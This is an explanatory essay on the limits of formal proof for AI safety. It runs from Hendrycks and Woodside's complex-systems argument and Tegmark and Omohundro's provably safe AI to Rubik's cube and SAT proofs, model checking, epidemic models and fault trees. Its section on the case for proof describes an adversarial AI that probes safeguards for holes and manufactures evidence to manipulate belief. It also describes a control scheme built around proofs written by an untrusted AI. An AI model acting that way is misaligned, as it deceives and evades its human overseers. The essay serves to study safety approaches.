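# Can Complex Systems Be Proved Safe? The Limits of Formal Proof, and What They Mean for AI Safety

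## What does it mean to say that preventing failure is not a mathematics problem?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm, and researchers in the field disagree about what mathematical proof can do for it. A proof settles a question for good. Nobody still tests whether the square root of two is a fraction, and if someone could prove in the same sense that an AI system will never do a certain kind of damage, nobody would need to test for that damage either. *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, a 2022 essay by the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, argues against this hope. "Preventing failure in a complex system is not a math problem," they wrote. The essay rejects the advice to think very hard about a problem until the solution has no holes. It argues that this is unlikely to work because people usually learn how a complex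 system fails from experience and testing.

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro defend the opposite view in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that an AI far more capable than its makers would need only one hole in its safeguards to get past them, so only a proof of safety is enough.

Hendrycks and Woodside name six properties that make complex systems hard to reason about at a whiteboard. One is that such systems have few symmetries. A symmetry is a change that leaves everything relevant the same, so that one case can stand for many. Two power stations on a grid, or two operators in a control room, are rarely interchangeable. Another property is that complex systems have few necessary and sufficient conditions. A whole number is even exactly when its last digit is even, but smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for cancer. Some smokers never get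 it and some non-smokers do, yet avoiding cigarettes is still good advice. A third is that causes and effects form loops. An AI model that recommends videos changes what people watch, and what people watch becomes its next training data.

The other three properties fit neural networks especially well. First, a network holds a great many partial concepts that each contribute a little to many outputs, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Three hundred partial concepts that can each be on or off give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Second, the network organises itself. Its programmers choose a measure of error, and training develops the network's content by reducing that error, so there is no blueprint whose reasoning a proof could follow. Third, each function is spread over many parts, so there is no single component to inspect.

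Hendrycks and Woodside conclude from the list that these properties make complex systems "very difficult" to analyse with proofs, a claim about effort that is milder than their slogan. Feedback and nonlinearity do not by themselves prevent mathematical analysis. Epidemiologists model the spread of disease with equations full of feedback, and mathematicians have proved that the training of some neural networks converges, though many results of this sort are statistical.

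### The terms

A *formal proof* is a chain of deductions from stated axioms in which a machine could check every step, such as an entry in Metamath, a public library of machine-readable mathematics. A *specification* is an exact statement of what a system must or must not do, for example that nobody can access a certain computer without valid credentials. A *model* is a mathematical description of a system and its surroundings, such as a list of which toy block stands on which. (A trained neural network is always called an "AI model" here.) *Formal verification* means proving that the model satisfies the specification.

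A successful verification produces a *guarantee*, a claim proved for every case the model allows. An absolute guarantee for an adding program covers every pair of numbers, including pairs nobody has tested. A guarantee can also be a bound on a probability, for example that a valve has less than a one-in-a-million chance of sticking each time it is used.

A *complex system* has many interacting parts whose combined behaviour cannot be worked out by studying each part alone. In a power grid, for example, the loss of one line pushes current onto others, which may then fail too. A *sociotechnical system* is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that build and run it. A nuclear arsenal is one because its launch procedure depends partly on hardware and partly on military staff following classified manuals. Hendrycks and Woodside count neural networks, the companies that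 operate them and the AI research community as complex systems, so their argument applies to all three.

### Structured, ill-structured and wicked problems

What would a problem have to be like for mathematics to settle it? The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, collected six conditions for what he called a well-structured problem:

1. There is a definite test for a proposed solution, and a machine could apply it.
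2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
3. The solver can represent the permitted moves from each state to the next.
4. The solver can represent any knowledge about the problem that it may acquire on the way.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the description of what each action does matches the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
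6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Theorem proving comes close to meeting all six conditions. A proof checker supplies the test, and the fifth condition holds automatically because no outside world is involved. But Simon found that the fourth condition is not fully met, since a stuck mathematician may borrow an analogy or switch to a different language, and nobody can list such resources beforehand. Chess is well structured for a single move but much less so over a whole game, because the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. An architect designing a new house starts with almost none of the six conditions met. There is no definite test of a good house, and the list of conceivable materials and shapes is endless. Models and drawings do not fully predict the finished building, and Simon gives the example of Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, which leaked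 although he presumably did not design them to.

Simon went further and wrote, admitting a slight exaggeration, that well-structured problems do not exist in the world. People make them by formalising ill-structured ones. A proof can begin only after someone has done this, and it does not establish whether they did it well. Simon's example is a program by Terry Winograd that moved toy blocks in a simulated world. The program's description of the blocks was complete and accurate, so any theorem it proved was true of them. A robot in a real room has an internal model that leaves out most of the room and predicts the effects of its actions imperfectly. The difference between the model in a proof and the world in which the system runs is the *model gap*. A second difference, the *requirement gap*, can arise at Simon's first condition, between what people need from a system and what is in its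 specification.

Large designs add another difficulty, because the requirements for their parts can conflict. Simon quotes a description from the 1920s of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship, with some fourteen departments settling the final details. Each group of experts had a fairly well-structured task, but the process as a whole met none of the six conditions. Near the end, the departments usually found that their requirements overlapped and could not all be met in full, so a conference had to work out compromises. A proof for each department's piece would not have removed the need for that conference.

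Simon still argued that no real boundary separates the two kinds of problem and that machines could tackle both with methods already known in 1973. Whether a problem counts as well structured depends partly on the power of the solver, so faster and more ingenious machines make the sixth condition easier to meet, which should encourage supporters of proof. Such machines help less with the first and fifth conditions, because even a machine that searches a trillion proofs a second needs somebody to state what counts as success, and it needs facts about the world that searching for proofs does not supply.

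The planning theorists Rittel and Webber (1973) argued in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* that a society whose members hold different values has no undisputed public good, so a policy on a social problem cannot be meaningfully correct or false. They called such problems *wicked*. Facts and values are entangled in them, rival explanations compete, each problem is connected to others, and there is no conclusive test of success. This difficulty is deeper than that of an ill-structured problem such as designing a house, where the architect can at least ask the client. The people a social policy is meant to serve disagree about what they want, and more computation will not resolve that disagreement.

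The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) applies these terms to AI. Its section *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, which has the same title as the 2022 essay, distinguishes puzzles, problems and wicked problems with everyday examples. Making a school timetable is a puzzle. The school knows which teachers take which classes and how many lessons each class needs, so it can work out a timetable without clashes logically. A refrigerator that does not cool is a problem, because no one knows at the start which part is faulty. Engineers understand refrigerators, though, so the repair should succeed once they find the fault. Plastic pollution is a wicked problem, with social, economic and environmental causes and remedies that are better or worse rather than right or wrong. When one university campus banned single-use water bottles, students who had forgotten their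 reusable ones bought more bottled sugary drinks.

The three cases differ in what a theorem could be about. For the timetable, it would be about whether any teacher is in two rooms at once. A computer can confirm that none is, or show by checking every possibility that no timetable will work. For the refrigerator, a proof might help after someone has diagnosed the fault. For plastic pollution, a proof about bottles on a campus could be correct and still leave out what people drink. The textbook groups AI safety as a whole with plastic pollution and rejects the idea that it is a mathematical puzzle someone could solve once and for all.

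That classification is open to two objections. First, Rittel and Webber held that a wicked problem gives planners no chance to learn by trial and error, but the textbook section says that making AI safe will probably require trial and error, so it evidently means a milder kind of wicked problem. Second, the label may be applied too broadly. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) argues that suitably realistic and precise versions of AI's hard problems are not wicked, and that people might therefore solve some of them. It concedes that the problems that directly involve human values are better candidates for the label, since they have no stopping rule and nobody can test a purported solution. This position seems more careful, because "AI safety" covers many tasks, and keeping intruders out of a computer is much more like the timetable than deciding what a powerful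 AI should be for. But a precise version of a problem may omit what people cared about, which reopens the requirement gap.

### The case for requiring proof

Tegmark and Omohundro base their case for mathematical proof on the threat of an adversary. Ordinary engineering has to cope with accidents, but a malicious AI, or a malicious person with a capable AI, would deliberately search for weak points and might find some that every tester missed. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that evidence and well-founded belief offer little protection against such an opponent, because it can manufacture evidence and manipulate belief. However intelligent it is, though, it cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

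The scheme depends on proofs being easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding one can be enormously hard. By contrast, one verifier for Metamath takes about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. Humans could therefore let an untrusted AI write both a program and the proof of its safety, provided that humans keep control of the specification and the checker. Software that supplies such a proof is called *proof-carrying code*, and the hardware in this plan would run nothing else. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of terrorists who use AI to design and release a virus, and describe how they would be blocked at every stage, from the design program and the chips it runs on to the DNA synthesiser and the drones. The later Guaranteed Safe AI proposal uses related ideas.

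Tegmark and Omohundro also offer a theoretical argument that nothing less than proof can be enough. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem states that whatever is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Let *T* be the axioms that describe a machine and *S* the statement that it is safe. If *S* has no proof from *T*, then some structure satisfies *T* and violates *S*. Tegmark and Omohundro add that computers have finitely many states, so somebody can violate any safety property that has no proof, and a capable enough AI may find out how. The theorem is sound, but this last step requires that *T* describe the machine completely. If *T* omits the fact that a certain door is welded shut, the structure that violates *S* may be one in which the door opens, and an attacker can't use that against the real machine. A proof of *S* from *T* also gives no protection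 against an attack through something that *T* leaves out.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described a very small working example. He and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers, a task whose specification nobody disputes. An automated tool then extracted the procedure the network had learned as a Python program, and they used Dafny, a language for verified programming, to prove that the procedure gives the right sum for any numbers. The proof covers only the extracted program and leaves the network unverified. Tegmark and Omohundro intend this, because they think the insides of language models are far too messy to verify easily, and they would have powerful systems run on extracted code instead.

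They acknowledge that some components of their plan do not yet exist, and they worry that only a human-level AI may be able to turn its own knowledge into code, by which time it could be too late. Their confidence rests on progress in automated proving. They report that AI systems could prove 56.5% of Metamath's theorems in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. In the talk, Tegmark also allowed for a weaker guarantee than making failure impossible. He suggested that advanced AI should be illegal unless it comes at least with quantitative safety bounds, like those drug companies must supply for side effects.

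### Impossible, impractical or insufficient

Opponents of this programme make at least three claims, often together: that proof of safety is impossible, that it is impractical, and that it is insufficient. Evidence for one may not support the others.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) claims that even if someone could construct a safe system, proving it safe "would still be impossible". The paper supports this partly by quoting the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, but he raises different doubts. He suspects that the only advanced AI anyone could prove safe would need an infeasible amount of computation, which makes proof impractical. He also points out that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories, in which case the proof would exist but would not ensure safety. A claim that proof is impossible needs an impossibility theorem that states precisely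 which systems and properties it covers. The paper also quotes an intuition that very complex systems cannot be proved safe, but this does not amount to such a theorem.

Hendrycks and Woodside's six properties give their most direct support to the claim that proof is impractical. That claim depends on how much effort proof takes, which can change. People have already proved properties of an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, with what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort". If AI systems take over most of that effort, an argument from difficulty made in 2022 may not hold for long. Anyone who claims that proof is impractical therefore has to say which systems and tools they mean, and as of what date.

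The claim that proof is insufficient would stand even if proofs were easy to produce, because it rests on the model gap, the requirement gap and everything in a sociotechnical system that nobody has formalised. Hendrycks and Woodside also make this claim, listing budgets, deadlines, competition and safety culture among the things that decide whether a technology does harm. Tegmark and Omohundro respond by including social systems in their definition of a provably compliant system, and they imagine formal rules for how societies amend other formal rules. Yet they grant that no amount of technical safety work will suffice if the first company to build a superintelligence can capture its government.

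One of their own examples shows how the gap arises. They report that for fifteen years the code guarding against an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000, and they cite this as a reason to verify critical infrastructure. But a proof that the lock opened only for the correct code would have been valid throughout. A specification that also ruled out guessable codes would have caught the fault, but only if somebody had thought to include that requirement.

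## How can one proof cover billions of cases?

Hendrycks and Woodside begin their list of obstacles to proof with the claim that complex systems have few symmetries. Nobody can check a very large number of cases one at a time, so a proof has to deal with many at once. Symmetry helps by letting one case stand for many. Mathematicians can also find an invariant or split the problem into independent parts.

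An *invariant* is a property that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. Suppose a counter starts at an even number and each step adds 2. An even number plus 2 is even, so the counter is even after one step, then after two, and so on. This reasoning, called *induction*, needs only two checks, one of the starting number and one of the step, to prove that the counter will never show 7, however long it runs. The hard part is finding the right property. "The counter does not show 7" is also true at every step, but it does not work as an invariant, because a counter showing 5 would satisfy it and the next step would lead to 7. To prove that the counter never shows 7, someone has to think of the broader claim that the number is always even.

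Splitting means dividing the cases into groups, proving the claim for each group separately, and proving that the groups cover every case. For instance, *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*. If *n* is even, both terms are even, and so is their sum. If *n* is odd, both terms are odd, and their sum is even. Every whole number is either even or odd, so these two short arguments cover infinitely many cases.

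### Twenty moves for any Rubik's cube

Work on the Rubik's cube has used all of these methods. The cube has eight corner pieces and twelve edge pieces that move around a fixed frame. A move is a turn of any face by 90 or 180 degrees. Someone who took the cube apart and put it back together at random could build about 5 × 10²⁰ arrangements, but turning the faces cannot reach most of them. Rokicki (2008), in *Twenty-Five Moves Suffice for Rubik’s Cube*, gives the invariants responsible:

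- The twists of the corners always add up to a multiple of 360 degrees, which only one arrangement in three satisfies.
- The number of flipped edges is always even, which halves what remains.
- The number of swaps needed to put the corners in place and the number needed for the edges are either both even or both odd, which halves it again.

Turning the faces can therefore reach only one in twelve arrangements. *Some Fundamental Theorems in Mathematics* (2018) gives the number of reachable positions as exactly 43,252,003,274,489,856,000. We can know without trying any moves that a cube with a single twisted corner is unsolvable.

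In 1981 Morwen Thistlethwaite proved that 52 moves are enough to solve any of these positions, and others lowered that limit over the following decades. In 1995 Michael Reid proved that one position, the "superflip", needs 20. In July 2010, Rokicki, Kociemba, Davidson and colleagues (2010) announced a proof in *God's Number is 20* that no position needs more than 20, so the hardest positions need exactly 20.

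They began by splitting the positions into 2,217,093,120 sets of 19,508,428,800 each. Two positions belong to the same set if they would look identical after the cube's coloured stickers were replaced with plainer ones that show only which way round each piece sits and which four edges belong in the middle layer. For each set, the program ran through short sequences of moves and ticked off the position that each sequence solves, until it had covered the whole set. A desktop computer could deal with about a billion positions a second this way, compared with 3,900 a second for random positions solved one at a time. Because Reid had shown that the superflip needs 20 moves, the program could accept any solution of 20 moves or fewer instead of searching for the shortest, which would have taken about 500 times as long.

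The team then used symmetry to reduce the number of sets. Turning a scrambled cube upside down does not make it harder to solve. There are 24 ways to hold a cube, and mirror images double that to 48. The sets are defined differently for the top and bottom than for the other faces, so only 16 of these symmetries apply to whole sets, which leaves about 139 million sets. The same cube, held with a different pair of faces at the top and bottom, usually falls into a different set, so the team needed only enough sets to include every position in at least one way of holding it. This reduced the number to 55,882,296. Solving them would have taken a good desktop computer about 35 years, and Google's computers finished in a few weeks.

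Symmetry and covering together cut the work by a factor of about 40. Without them, the same program would have needed roughly 1,400 computer-years, a large but conceivable amount. Handling positions in sets saved far more, a factor of about 250,000. That saving also depends on regularity, because the same 18 moves must be available in every position and have the same effect on the pieces. If one face jammed in some positions but not in others, the sets would no longer be alike.

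A rougher answer would have taken much less computing. One move leads from a set to its neighbour, so if 20 moves are enough for every position in one set, 21 are enough for every position in the neighbouring set. Rokicki had used this kind of reasoning in 2008 to prove that 25 moves always suffice, with results for only 3,868 sets and an estimated 1,500 hours of computing.

Nobody can read a proof of this kind in full, so confidence in it depends on confidence in the program. In 2008 Rokicki compared his fast program with a slow, simple one, switched each shortcut off and on to see whether the results changed, and used computers with error-correcting memory. The 2010 team published their source code. These precautions are sensible, but they only test the program, and the result is not a formal proof.

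### A proof with almost no symmetry

A 2016 proof does meet that standard, with hardly any symmetry to exploit. It concerns whether whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*², as 3, 4 and 5 do. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that the numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured this way, but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. A computer can check a successful colouring in a second. To show that none exists for 7,825, a proof has to exclude 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, a number with 2,356 digits.

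The problem's only symmetry is that red and blue are interchangeable. Heule and colleagues used it to fix the colour of 2,520, the number that occurs in the most triples. This halves the number of colourings to check, but the result still has 2,356 digits.

The main saving came from working out the consequences of each choice of colour. If 3 and 4 are both red, 5 must be blue, and that may force the colours of other numbers. After enough choices the forced colours contradict each other, which rules out every colouring that shares those choices. The program split the problem into a million subproblems, each fixing the colours of between 12 and 49 numbers, and then split those into billions of smaller ones. It found a contradiction in every one, and a separate proof showed that the million subproblems covered all the possibilities. Choosing well where to split mattered more than the symmetry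 did. The team expected standard settings to take about 300,000 hours of processor time, but after they tuned the program it took about 35,000.

The complete proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues also published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can reconstruct it. Checking the proof took about 16,000 processor hours. Nobody has to trust the program that found the proof, but people still have to check that a 19-line program correctly translated the question into logic.

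It is harder to say why the theorem is true. In every successful colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 that follows the team's choice for 2,520, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 share one colour, and 625 and 7,800 share the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can have neither colour. But we know that these four numbers must have those colours only from the enormous computation. Heule and colleagues compare proofs of this kind to a heap of random information and leave open whether a human-readable proof exists. The lack of symmetry made the proof vastly longer and much less enlightening, but the result is just as certain.

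### Fifty machines

Engineers face the same problem of numbers when they verify hardware and software. In *model checking*, a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach and looks for one that violates the specification. *Automatic Techniques for Detecting and Exploiting Symmetry in Model Checking* (Donaldson, 2007) describes the main obstacle, *state explosion*. In the worst case, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components, so models of realistic systems are often too large to check.

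Fifty machines that can each be on or off have 2⁵⁰ possible states, or about 10¹⁵, if they all differ. If they are interchangeable, only the number that are on matters, so there are 51 distinguishable states, from none to fifty. A program that examines a million states a second would finish the 51 at once but need about 36 years for the 2⁵⁰. One more machine doubles the number of states if the machines all differ, but adds only one if they are interchangeable.

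*Symmetry reduction* keeps only one state from each group of equivalent ones. *Symmetry in Temporal Logic Model Checking* (Miller, Donaldson and Calder, 2006) explains it with two identical processes that share a resource. Each process is idle, waiting or using the resource, and a token decides whose turn it is. Suppose process 1 is idle while process 2 is waiting and has the token. Swapping their roles gives an equivalent state, so the checker needs only one of the two. With *n* interchangeable components, the model can shrink by a factor of up to *n*!, the number of ways to order them, which is 3,628,800 for ten components. *Symmetry and Model Checking* (Emerson and Sistla, 1996) reported "significant, even exponential savings" for systems with many identical processes.

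The method is safe only if the specification also treats the components alike. "The two processes never use the resource at the same time" treats them alike, so a proof of it for the reduced model also holds for the full one. "Process 2 never uses the resource" singles out one process. In an example from Miller and colleagues, this statement is true of the reduced model, because only process 1 happens to use the resource in the states that model keeps, but false of the full system. Identical parts can therefore lose their symmetry when people need different things from them, as when one of fifty identical generators supplies an operating theatre.

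Recognising symmetry also takes work, because a checker has to decide whether each new state is equivalent to one it has already seen. *Symmetry Reductions in Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and colleagues, 1998) proved that in general this is at least as hard as deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their nodes, a problem that no known method solves quickly in every case. If all the components are interchangeable, though, the checker can simply sort them.

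Other ways of shrinking a model don't need identical parts. If two actions, such as running a pump and printing a page, don't affect each other, their order makes no difference. *Partial order reduction* lets the checker examine one order and skip the other. Miller and colleagues report that in some systems this reduces the growth in the number of states from exponential to polynomial, which is much slower. It doesn't shrink the model where every action depends on every other. *Symmetry and Reduced Symmetry in Model-Checking* extends symmetry methods to some systems that have little or no symmetry. Where exhaustive checking is still impractical, engineers may use combinatorial testing, which covers every combination of a few settings rather than every combination of all of them.

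### Broken symmetry and organised complexity

Large systems tend to have few symmetries, and physics offers one explanation. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) argued that a really big system usually has less symmetry than the laws that govern it. By symmetry he meant that a system looks the same from different viewpoints. For ordinary matter, the laws of physics are the same for left and right, and small molecules share this symmetry. In ammonia, a nitrogen atom sits to one side of three hydrogen atoms, but it moves to the other side and back about 30 billion times a second, so over time it spends equal amounts of time on both sides. Heavier molecules of the same shape flip more slowly or not measurably at all. A sugar molecule made by a living organism, with about forty atoms, coils in one direction and never turns into its mirror image, although the laws allow both forms. Physicists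 call this *broken symmetry*.

Anderson concluded that people may know all the laws that the parts obey and still be unable to work out how the whole behaves, which supports Hendrycks and Woodside. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, about thirty years before they managed to explain it. But Anderson conceded that there may be no useful parallel with biological and cultural systems.

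His argument also concerns the symmetry of a system's state, but a proof can use the symmetry of its rules. A scrambled Rubik's cube looks irregular, yet the 2010 proof could use the cube's symmetries because they belong to the way the faces turn. Similarly, anything physicists prove about a left-handed molecule in some surroundings also holds for its mirror image in mirrored surroundings. A power grid is a harder case because its stations follow different rules.

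In *Science and Complexity*, the mathematician Warren Weaver (1948) distinguished three kinds of problem to explain which ones science was equipped to handle. The path of one billiard ball is a problem of simplicity, with few variables and an exact law. Two or three balls are already surprisingly difficult. With millions of balls the problem becomes manageable again, because averages such as the number of collisions per second are steady even though nobody can follow a single ball. Weaver called this *disorganised complexity*. Between the two he placed *organised complexity*, in which a moderate number of closely connected variables are too irregular for a simple formula and too organised for averages. For these problems, he wrote, "something more is needed than the mathematics of averages" (quoted in *Warren Weaver's "science and complexity" revisited*).

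Weaver expected large computers and teams drawn from many sciences to make great progress on such problems within fifty years. Ross Wirth, who introduced a reprint of the essay nearly sixty years later, was somewhat surprised that science was not further along. The Pythagorean triples problem suggests that Weaver was right about computers, at least in pure mathematics. It involves a few thousand closely connected variables with no simple pattern, and a computer produced a proof. But that problem came with an exact and complete description, which the biological and social problems Weaver had in mind lack.

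### What equations can show about an epidemic

A reader who commented on Hendrycks and Woodside's essay objected that scientists do analyse nonlinear systems, by using statistics, differential equations and repeated calculation, and gave epidemic models as an example. The simplest standard model of an epidemic shows how much this objection establishes. It divides a population into a fraction *S* who can still catch the disease, a fraction *I* who are infectious, and the rest, who have recovered and are immune. Two equations describe how these fractions change:

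d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI*

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI* − γ*I*

Here β measures how readily infectious people pass on the disease, and γ measures how quickly they recover. The ratio *R*₀ = β/γ is the average number of people one case infects when everyone else is susceptible. The product *SI* makes the equations nonlinear, and infections create feedback by leading to more infections.

Mathematicians can still prove a lot about this model. The number of infectious people grows only while *S* is greater than 1/*R*₀. The quantity *S* + *I* − (ln *S*)/*R*₀ stays constant throughout the epidemic, and mathematicians can use this invariant to calculate the size of the outbreak without tracking it day by day. If *R*₀ is 2 and the epidemic starts with a few cases, at most about 15% of the population is infectious at once, and about 80% eventually catch the disease.

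The model is this simple because it treats people as interchangeable. A thousand people who can each be susceptible, infectious or recovered have 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states if we track each person, but only 501,501 if we just count how many are in each condition. Treating the fifty machines as interchangeable reduced the number of states in the same way. The equations therefore work partly because they assume a kind of symmetry that Hendrycks and Woodside consider rare. Modellers can relax the assumption, for example by treating people as interchangeable only within an age group, but each extra distinction adds variables and more contact rates to measure.

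The equations also leave out chance, which matters most when there are few cases. If *R*₀ is 2, they always show an outbreak growing from a single infected person. In the corresponding model with random infections and recoveries, about half of such outbreaks die out by themselves. The equations don't show who will fall ill, either. If people stay at home because of the news, β changes, so the theorem is still true of the model but no longer describes the real outbreak.

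The Rubik's cube allows a direct comparison of a statistical estimate with a proof. Hirata (2024), in *Probabilistic estimates of the diameters of the Rubik's Cube groups*, estimated how many moves the hardest position needs by treating positions like cards in a set collected at random. The estimate depends roughly on two numbers, the number of positions and the number of new positions that each extra move opens up. If only quarter turns count as moves, it gives 26, which is correct. If half turns also count as one move, it gives 22, but the proved answer is 20. For the smaller 2 × 2 × 2 cube, under a less common way of counting moves, the estimate is 9 and the true answer is 10.

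That last error is small, but it is in the dangerous direction for anyone who needs a limit that no case exceeds. Testing could mislead in the same way. The 2010 team estimated that about 490 million positions of the standard cube need 20 moves, so a billion random scrambles would have only about a 1% chance of including one. Someone who ran that test would probably conclude that 19 moves are always enough. That mistake would be harmless for many purposes, but it would matter against the adversary Tegmark and Omohundro fear. The commenter partly agreed, granting that absolute certainty belongs to pure mathematics and logic.

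### Proof without symmetry

Symmetry can shorten a proof, but a proof can also be short without it. Suppose fifty machines, no two alike, share a power supply with a limit of 100 kilowatts. They all start switched off. A controller switches a machine on only if the total load will stay within the limit, and switching a machine off reduces the load. The load therefore stays within the limit in every state the machines can reach. This argument is hardly longer than the one about the even counter. It uses only one number for each machine, its load, so their other differences do not matter.

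The argument requires that the loads can be added up. If one machine draws more power while its neighbour is running, the controller can use the highest load each machine could draw. This is a *sound over-approximation*, a model that allows everything the real system can do and perhaps more. The proof remains valid, although the controller will sometimes leave a machine off unnecessarily. If the machines affect each other in so many ways that nobody can determine the highest load, the proof fails.

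This makes interdependence a more serious obstacle than the lack of symmetry. Partial order reduction needs actions that do not affect each other, and splitting works best when each part can be settled mostly on its own. Hendrycks and Woodside also list feedback loops and functions spread over many parts, which weaken even methods that don't rely on symmetry, so their list as a whole is a stronger argument than its first item. Even so, the numbers in the Pythagorean triples problem are also closely connected, and enough computing produced a proof.

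Engineers can sometimes avoid the difficulty by designing a system around an invariant, as with the controller. A trained neural network is not designed this way, so engineers must look for an invariant after training, and a useful one may not exist.

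## Do failures of complex systems have a root cause?

Hendrycks and Woodside also write that complex systems have few "boolean connectives", and they add "no root cause" in brackets. Boolean connectives are the words "and", "or" and "not" when used to join statements that are either true or false. A *root cause* is a single condition that people name as the explanation of a failure, and whose removal would have prevented it. The essay treats the lack of a root cause and the scarcity of boolean connectives as one obstacle, but an accident might have several causes, none of them the root cause, and still be described exactly using "and" and "or". Engineers have drawn up such descriptions, called *fault trees*, since 1961, when they introduced them to look for possible faults in a missile launch control system.

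### A fault tree for a fish doorbell

Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, give a small example from the Dutch city of Utrecht, where migrating fish must pass through a lock. Members of the public who see fish on an underwater camera can ring an online doorbell to alert the lock's operator, who can also watch the camera directly. The lock doesn't open if the electricity fails, or if neither the public nor the operator acts.

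The failure occurs if the public's lapse (A) and the operator's lapse (B) both occur, or if the power cut (C) occurs. A *cut set* is any set of events that together produce the failure. A *minimal cut set* is a cut set that no longer produces the failure if any one of its events is removed. {A, B, C} is a cut set but not a minimal one, because C is enough by itself. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {A, B} and {C}.

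Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, sets out how to get from cut sets to probabilities. Suppose that whenever fish arrive, A and B each have a probability of 0.01 and C has a probability of 0.00001, and that the three events are independent. Then:

P(A and B) = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 0.00011

The lock stays shut about once in 9,000 times. A power cut is the only event that can keep it shut by itself, but the two lapses together account for about 91% of the risk. Eliminating power cuts would reduce the risk by 9%, while making the operator ten times less likely to miss the fish would reduce it by 82%.

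Jahanian also analyzes a larger system that detects and contains a hazard, with three sensors, a logic unit, a relay and two valves. Each of its seven minimal cut sets is a pair of failures. No single failure can disable the system, so a search for one sufficient cause would never find one. An engineer can still calculate that both valves failing together accounts for about 95% of the risk, and start with the valves.

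### Cook's argument

Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that a catastrophe in a complex system always requires several small failures together, each necessary and none sufficient. His treatise consists of eighteen short points about systems such as hospitals, transport and power generation. Because these systems are dangerous, people surround them with backup equipment, training, procedures and rules, which stop most single failures. Many small flaws are present at any moment. Removing them all would cost too much, and it is hard to see beforehand how a given flaw might contribute to an accident.

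After an accident, investigators often pick one flaw as the root cause. Cook called this "fundamentally wrong" and thought it reflected a social need to blame something specific rather than an understanding of how systems fail. Hindsight makes the mistake easier to make, because warning signs look more obvious to people who know the outcome than they did at the time.

But "necessary" and "jointly sufficient" are terms of Boolean logic. The failures in the accident Cook describes form a minimal cut set with several members, so an engineer can accept his whole argument against root causes and still draw the fault tree. Cook's account also implies that, because each failure was necessary, fixing any one of them would have prevented that particular accident. If the public and the operator both miss the fish while the power is on, both lapses fit the definition of a root cause, and there is no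 logical reason to choose one over the other.

Cook replies that an exact repeat of an accident is already very unlikely, because the mixture of flaws keeps changing, and that the remedy may add complexity that creates new ways to fail. One of Jahanian's examples illustrates this danger. When a gas pipe leaks, an isolation valve should close. If it stays open and something ignites the gas, the gas explodes. If it closes, pressure builds up behind it, and a relief valve should let the gas out. If the relief valve sticks, the pipe bursts beside a permanent source of ignition and the gas explodes there.

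Jahanian gives the leak, the ignition and the failure of each valve a probability of 5%, which makes the probability of an explosion 0.25%. Suppose investigators blame an explosion on the isolation valve and install one that never fails. The leak and the stuck relief valve are now enough for an explosion, and their joint probability is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so the perfect valve makes no difference. This supports Cook's warning about remedies, but it also supports formal analysis, because drawing the tree would have shown this before the valve was installed.

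### Root cause analysis in hospitals

Cook offers no accident statistics, but researchers have studied what happens when hospitals look for root causes. Health services investigate serious incidents using *root cause analysis*, a method borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a real case in which a patient received the wrong lens during a cataract operation. The investigators found that an assistant had brought the wrong lens into the operating room, the surgeon had brought the right one, and the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol that emphasised the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, and added training, better documentation and a poster. A year later, another patient at the same hospital received the wrong lens, this time one the surgeon had chosen.

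Peerally and colleagues list eight problems with root cause analysis as hospitals use it. The first is the name, which encourages investigators to look for one cause and tell a simple story that leads up to it. Most of the others have little to do with looking for a single cause. The investigators are usually local staff who work to a deadline and lack the expertise of professional accident investigators. They may stop at a cause that suits everyone. Hospitals carry out only between 45% and 70% of the recommended actions, and they seldom pool what they learn from separate incidents. An inquiry that looked for ten contributing factors could have all these other problems too, so the poor record of root cause analysis is only partly evidence against the idea of a root cause.

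*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 root cause analyses done at one large American teaching hospital between 2001 and 2008. The hospital's investigators proposed remedies in 106 of them. Training made up 20% of these remedies, changes to a process 19.6% and reminders of an existing policy 15.2%. Relatively few remedies redesigned something to remove the hazard, which safety engineers consider the most effective kind. After staff left a sponge inside a patient, for instance, the investigators called the hospital's counting policy "effective as written despite this occurrence" and proposed to re-emphasise it at meetings.

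The hospital analysed every case of an object left inside a patient, but such cases kept occurring throughout the eight years. Kellogg and colleagues attribute such repeats to weak remedies. That is plausible, but they had no comparable hospital that used stronger remedies or did no analyses, so nobody can tell from their data how many incidents the analyses prevented.

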